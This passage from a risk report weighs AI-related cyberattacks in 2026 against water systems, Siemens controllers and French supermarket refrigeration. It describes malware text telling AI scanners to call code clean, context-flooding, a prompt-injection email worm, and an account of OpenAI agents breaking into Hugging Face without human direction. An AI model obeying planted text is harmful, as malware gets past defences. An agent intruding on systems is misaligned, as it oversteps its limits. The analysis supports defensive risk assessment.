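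ESET describes an attempt but doesn't claim that it worked. The comment suggests that the group expected an AI scanner, but it doesn't prove that the target had one. The result would also depend on what the scanner does after a refusal. If it passes the file to a person, the comment draws attention to the malware, but if it lets through any file it hasn't flagged as malicious, the malware gets in. ESET therefore recommends running further checks when a model gives no answer, and never relying on one model alone to declare code safe.

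Other attackers have tried similar tricks. ESET cites malicious software packages containing text that told any AI reading them to report the code as clean. Another package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can consider at once. Ordinary detection methods still work against such files, according to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). The danger is greatest for organisations that have replaced those methods with a language model.

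### What incident databases can show

Real attackers also tampered with Amazon Q, Cline and LiteLLM, as described earlier, and many companies use these programming tools. Nobody has publicly linked a death, or a loss near $1 billion, to any of these cases or to GuardBreaker.

Worse attacks may have happened without appearing in incident databases. These databases rely largely on news reports, and armies, intelligence agencies and companies often keep attacks secret. A utility may also blame a faulty model for an error that an attacker caused. Most databases group events by whether AI was involved, so a search for attacks on AI systems also returns many cases in which attackers used AI as a tool.

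The entries can also overstate harm. The OECD entry on industrial controllers mentioned earlier presents disruption as a fact. The official warning it is based on, about Siemens controllers, describes attackers studying the devices and developing ways to attack them. It lists disruption and damaged equipment only as possible results.

### The attacks on ordinary controllers in 2026

Five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued that warning on 19 August in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They explain that attackers were using AI to write programs that could read and change data on the controllers while passing for normal monitoring software. The agencies think the attackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure later, but do not name a culprit. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI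 likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

Three weeks earlier, on 26 and 27 July, attackers had hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). The worst reported effect was in the small city of Braham, where the attackers switched off the controls for the well and treatment plant. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. It found no damage to the plant or change in water quality, as IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'* reports. Staff in other cities kept the water running, in at least one case by operating equipment manually. Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its own systems, all of which were operating safely, according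 to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

Minnesota has not said who was responsible for the hacks. The security company Tenable suspects a group linked to Iran, because the timing and methods resemble the group's earlier attacks. DiMolfetta obtained a memo to the water industry that mentions Iran but gives no direct evidence that it was involved in Minnesota (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026).

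The French attack did more visible damage. On the night of 11 October, hackers took over refrigeration systems in shops across the country and raised the temperature to 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French spy and cyber agencies counted 700 affected sites and at least 15 fires. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but the hackers also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. That night they also targeted equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026).

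French officials put the food losses at tens of millions of euros. If the total was €50 million, each site lost about €71,000 on average. At that rate, an attack on all of France's roughly 10,000 supermarkets would cost about €710 million, which is close to the billion-dollar threshold in the American state laws. This excludes the shortages that would follow if a country lost most of its chilled food in one night.

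France blames Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its investigators cite the computers and networks used in the attack, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. Iran denies involvement. Two pro-Russian groups had claimed the attack five days before France accused the unit, but Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, noted that nobody had proved they were responsible. The European Commission acknowledged the French finding without confirming it independently, according to IBTimes UK's *'Unable To Manage Fridges'*. France's published evidence is stronger than a claim in a video, but outsiders can't check all of it.

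A second wave in early November affected refrigeration in at least 11 European countries and also reached French blood banks. Authorities have not established that one group was behind every case. The Korea Times reports that blood bank staff stopped the attack before it damaged any blood products. The Straits Times reports that they had to move some of the blood to other cold stores, which may also be true.

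| Case in 2026 | Role of AI | Best-supported facts | Unproven or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota waterworks, July | None reported | More than 30 systems affected, one plant offline | Iranian involvement |
| Siemens controllers, August | Attackers' tool | Reconnaissance and development of attack methods | Harm already done |
| GuardBreaker, August | Target | An attempt to obstruct an AI scanner | Whether it worked |
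| French refrigeration, October | None reported | About 700 sites, at least 15 fires | Iran's responsibility, which Iran denies |

In Mexico, an attacker used AI in a failed attack on a water utility. Like the case of the Siemens controllers, this one involved AI as a tool and doesn't show what happens when an AI system is itself attacked.

### Why attack the AI if there is an easier route?

The main sceptical argument is that an attacker who can reach the equipment directly has no reason to fool an AI first. The French case supports this strongly, because an attacker with a list of control pages open to the internet did not need to know anything about machine learning. A few days before the attack, a scan by the company IPinfo found 1,331 such pages in France for one brand of refrigeration system, more than in the 72 other countries and territories combined. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs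 de supermarchés français* (2026) reports that about 85% ran software with known flaws and that most had been online for at least six months.

By this argument, the AI makes an attack worse only if it lets the attacker reach something they otherwise couldn't, spreads the attack more widely or delays its discovery. Suppose an attacker has time for one attempt. Hacking some controllers directly has a 30% chance of causing $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $15 million. Fooling the AI that manages the same equipment has a 10% chance of causing the same damage, an expected loss of $5 million. The attacker hacks the controllers directly, so the AI's weakness adds no danger. But if the AI manages 20 times as much equipment, the expected loss from fooling it rises to $100 million and the worst loss to $1 billion.

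AI did not give attackers new access in the French or Minnesota attacks. It could give them a way into a better-protected target, such as a plant whose controllers are not on the internet but whose maintenance assistant reads documents from outside. Easier routes can also close quickly. Only 316 of the 1,331 French control pages were still online two days after the attack. As owners disconnect their equipment, an AI that still has a connection becomes more attractive to attackers by comparison.

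Attackers can already reach many shops without AI, because many use the same poorly protected controllers. Even so, the French attackers affected only about 7% of the country's supermarkets. An intruder who broke into a company that supplied AI to most supermarkets could reach far more. The tampering with programmers' tools in 2026 was an early sign of that danger.

Attackers can also delay detection without AI. Four days before the Minnesota attacks, American agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were changing the readings on operators' screens and disabling alarms on ordinary controllers, according to The Hacker News. A corrupted AI might still hide an attack for longer. Shop staff will notice a freezer at 50°C, but they may miss one that an AI keeps a few degrees too warm while reporting normal temperatures. Hackers used GuardBreaker to try to delay detection of conventional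 malware.

The sceptical argument therefore explains the 2026 attacks on infrastructure well. It is weaker where attackers have to get past the AI itself to reach their goal. An air force whose drones face an AI-guided defence has to fool, overwhelm or destroy that defence. A spy service that wants to mislead a rival has a similar problem if an AI sorts the rival's intelligence, although it could also try to mislead the analysts.

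Attackers who use AI as a tool may find old equipment even easier to attack. The five agencies that issued the Siemens warning think AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attacks on controllers. In the near term, this could increase attacks on old equipment more than attacks on AI systems.

### What the worst computer worms cost

The largest losses from past cyberattacks give some idea of what a fast-spreading attack through shared AI could cost. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, were worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) that neither used nor targeted AI.

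The WannaCry worm locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Estimates of the damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The worm disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues compared infected hospitals with others and found no rise in deaths. The damage could have been greater if a researcher had not stopped most of the spread the same day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

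Russian military hackers released the NotPetya worm by altering an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. The worm made data permanently unreadable and spread far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, far above the threshold in the American state laws but far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Investigators have not tied large numbers of deaths to NotPetya.

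These losses, like those from the accidental CrowdStrike failure, suggest that a weakness shared by many systems can cause billions of dollars of damage without mass deaths. A similar attack through AI could kill more people if the AI controlled equipment that the 2017 worms did not reach, but the attack would first have to spread.

In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in a laboratory that a prompt injection could spread between AI email assistants by making each one copy the malicious text into its own messages. Such a worm keeps growing only if each victim produces, on average, more than one new victim. If each hijacked assistant wrote to 50 people who use the same kind of assistant, the lowest attack success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 0.5%, would produce 0.25 new victims per victim, and the worm would soon die out. The highest rate, 8.5%, would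 produce 4.25, so a worm that started with one victim would add about 1,400 in the fifth round alone.

The real spread would be slower, because people share many of the same contacts. The company that runs the assistant could also block the message for all its users at once, a defence that nobody had against NotPetya. Even a small improvement in the model's resistance could have a large effect. In this example, cutting the success rate from 3% to 1% would make the worm shrink instead of grow.

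### Do cyberattacks achieve anything strategic?

Many scholars doubt that cyberattacks can decide wars or force governments to change policy. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. Erik Gartzke pointed out in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the damage is usually temporary, so an attacker who switches off a country's radar gains little without aircraft ready to attack while it is down.

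Lennart Maschmeyer describes a practical limit on cyberattacks in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers want their operations to be fast, to have strong effects and to stay under control, but improving one of these usually makes at least one of the others worse. NotPetya had strong effects, but its makers lost control of it and it hit Russian companies too. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), a statistical study by Kostyuk and Zhukov, compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found little sign that the cyberattacks affected events on the battlefield.

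The French attack fits this pattern so far. It ruined food and frightened shopkeepers, and France responded by summoning Iran's ambassador and seeking European sanctions. If Iran was responsible and wanted to change French policy, it has not visibly succeeded.

But states may behave differently in war. The Straits Times places the French attack among the cyber incidents of the Iran war that began in February 2026. GovAI thinks states hold back from attacking power grids mainly because they fear retaliation, and a government already under bombardment has less to fear. It may also have missiles or troops ready to exploit a brief failure, which meets Gartzke's condition. Russia tried this in February 2022, when its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine. Ukraine's forces lost communications but kept fighting.

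Another reply is that giving AI more authority could weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off. Hackers are slow partly because they must learn how an unfamiliar plant works before they can damage it. An AI agent that runs the plant already has the knowledge and permissions, so whoever hijacks it could act sooner and do more damage. The attacker would still have trouble controlling the agent, which might misinterpret instructions or behave differently on each attempt. No known attack has tested this argument, and it depends on infrastructure operators giving AI much more authority than most have so far.

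### Who would attack, and what holds them back?

**States** can do the most. They can spend years getting into a supplier, test their methods on copies of the target and combine an attack with military force. In peacetime, they are restrained by fear of retaliation and the risk of revealing a method they would rather save for a war. These restraints work less well if the victim can't tell who attacked. France took four weeks to accuse Iran, and Iran still denies responsibility. France has reserved the right to respond with public and secret measures, according to The Tribune's *Unable to manage fridges*.

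**Criminals** usually want money, which gives them a reason to keep their victims in business and avoid the attention that mass deaths would bring. After a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut its American fuel pipeline in May 2021, the group behind the software claimed it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society. The gang that attacked Ireland's health service the same month gave the government the decryption tool without payment. This restraint came after the damage, and it did not stop other gangs from attacking hospitals. Criminals who hijacked a shared AI supplier could cause far more harm than they intended, because they might not know which services depended on it.

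**Terrorists** may want mass deaths, so moral limits and bad publicity restrain them least. Their main obstacle is a lack of the skill needed to attack an industrial system, and guns, vehicles and explosives are easier to use and more certain to kill. AI tools that write attack programs could reduce the skill they need. But a group that wants a predictable result would still prefer a bomb to an attack that depends on defeating several separate safeguards.

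**Insiders** can skip the hardest step, which is getting access. Vitek Boden had worked for the company that installed a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia. In 2000, after the council refused him a job, he used a radio and a computer to interfere with the system's pumps. About 800,000 litres of sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and Boden went to prison. An insider at an AI supplier could alter a model that thousands of customers use. Few people with such access want to kill strangers, and investigators can often trace changes to the account used to make them. But a foreign state might still bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own agent hired.

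These restraints depend on a person who can weigh the consequences. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them, so the threat of prison or retaliation could influence only the people responsible for such agents.

### What are the published probabilities?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability that an attack on an AI system will kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The available figures cover broader or different events.

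In 2015, Lloyd's judged that its blackout scenario fell within the one-in-200-year level of risk that insurers must be able to withstand. If that means a 0.5% chance each year, the chance over ten years is about 5%. Lloyd's had to rely on judgement because no such attack had happened.

Britain's National Risk Register for 2023 estimated the chance of a serious cyberattack on infrastructure at between 5% and 25% over two years, and rated the impact as moderate. Officials base such ratings on intelligence and expert advice. The estimate covers any cyberattack on infrastructure, so officials presumably thought an equally severe attack through the infrastructure's AI was no more likely.

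General forecasts of AI catastrophe can be misleading here. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave about 2%. The question covered AI disasters with any cause, including systems escaping human control, so these figures provide little evidence about the risk from hostile attacks on a utility's or an army's AI.

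The lack of a known catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe had a 26% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5% chance of none in ten years. With only three years of experience, the yearly chance could be as high as 63% and there would still be a 5% chance of a clean record. Few experts would believe such high figures, but their reasons would come from knowledge of the systems and attackers, not from the short record.

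Past cyberattacks allow a rough estimate of the risk of large financial losses. By common estimates, at least four deliberate attacks since 2017 cost more than $1 billion each: NotPetya, WannaCry, the 2024 ransomware attack on the American health payments company Change Healthcare, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. That is about 0.4 a year. If one in 20 future attacks of this size went through an AI system, the chance of one would be about 2% a year, or 18% over a decade. If one in five did, the chance would be about 8% a year, or 55% over a decade. Nobody has measured the real share, and it will probably rise as companies give AI more access. The state laws might leave out much of the cost of these four attacks, because it was not property damage.

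The same method does not work for mass deaths, because researchers have not attributed as many as 50 deaths to any one of these four attacks. Even McGlave and colleagues' estimate of 42 to 67 deaths covers six years of ransomware attacks on many American hospitals. An attack on AI could kill thousands only if a long regional blackout, a war or some other emergency multiplied its effects, so the probability of such an attack depends heavily on how likely those emergencies are.
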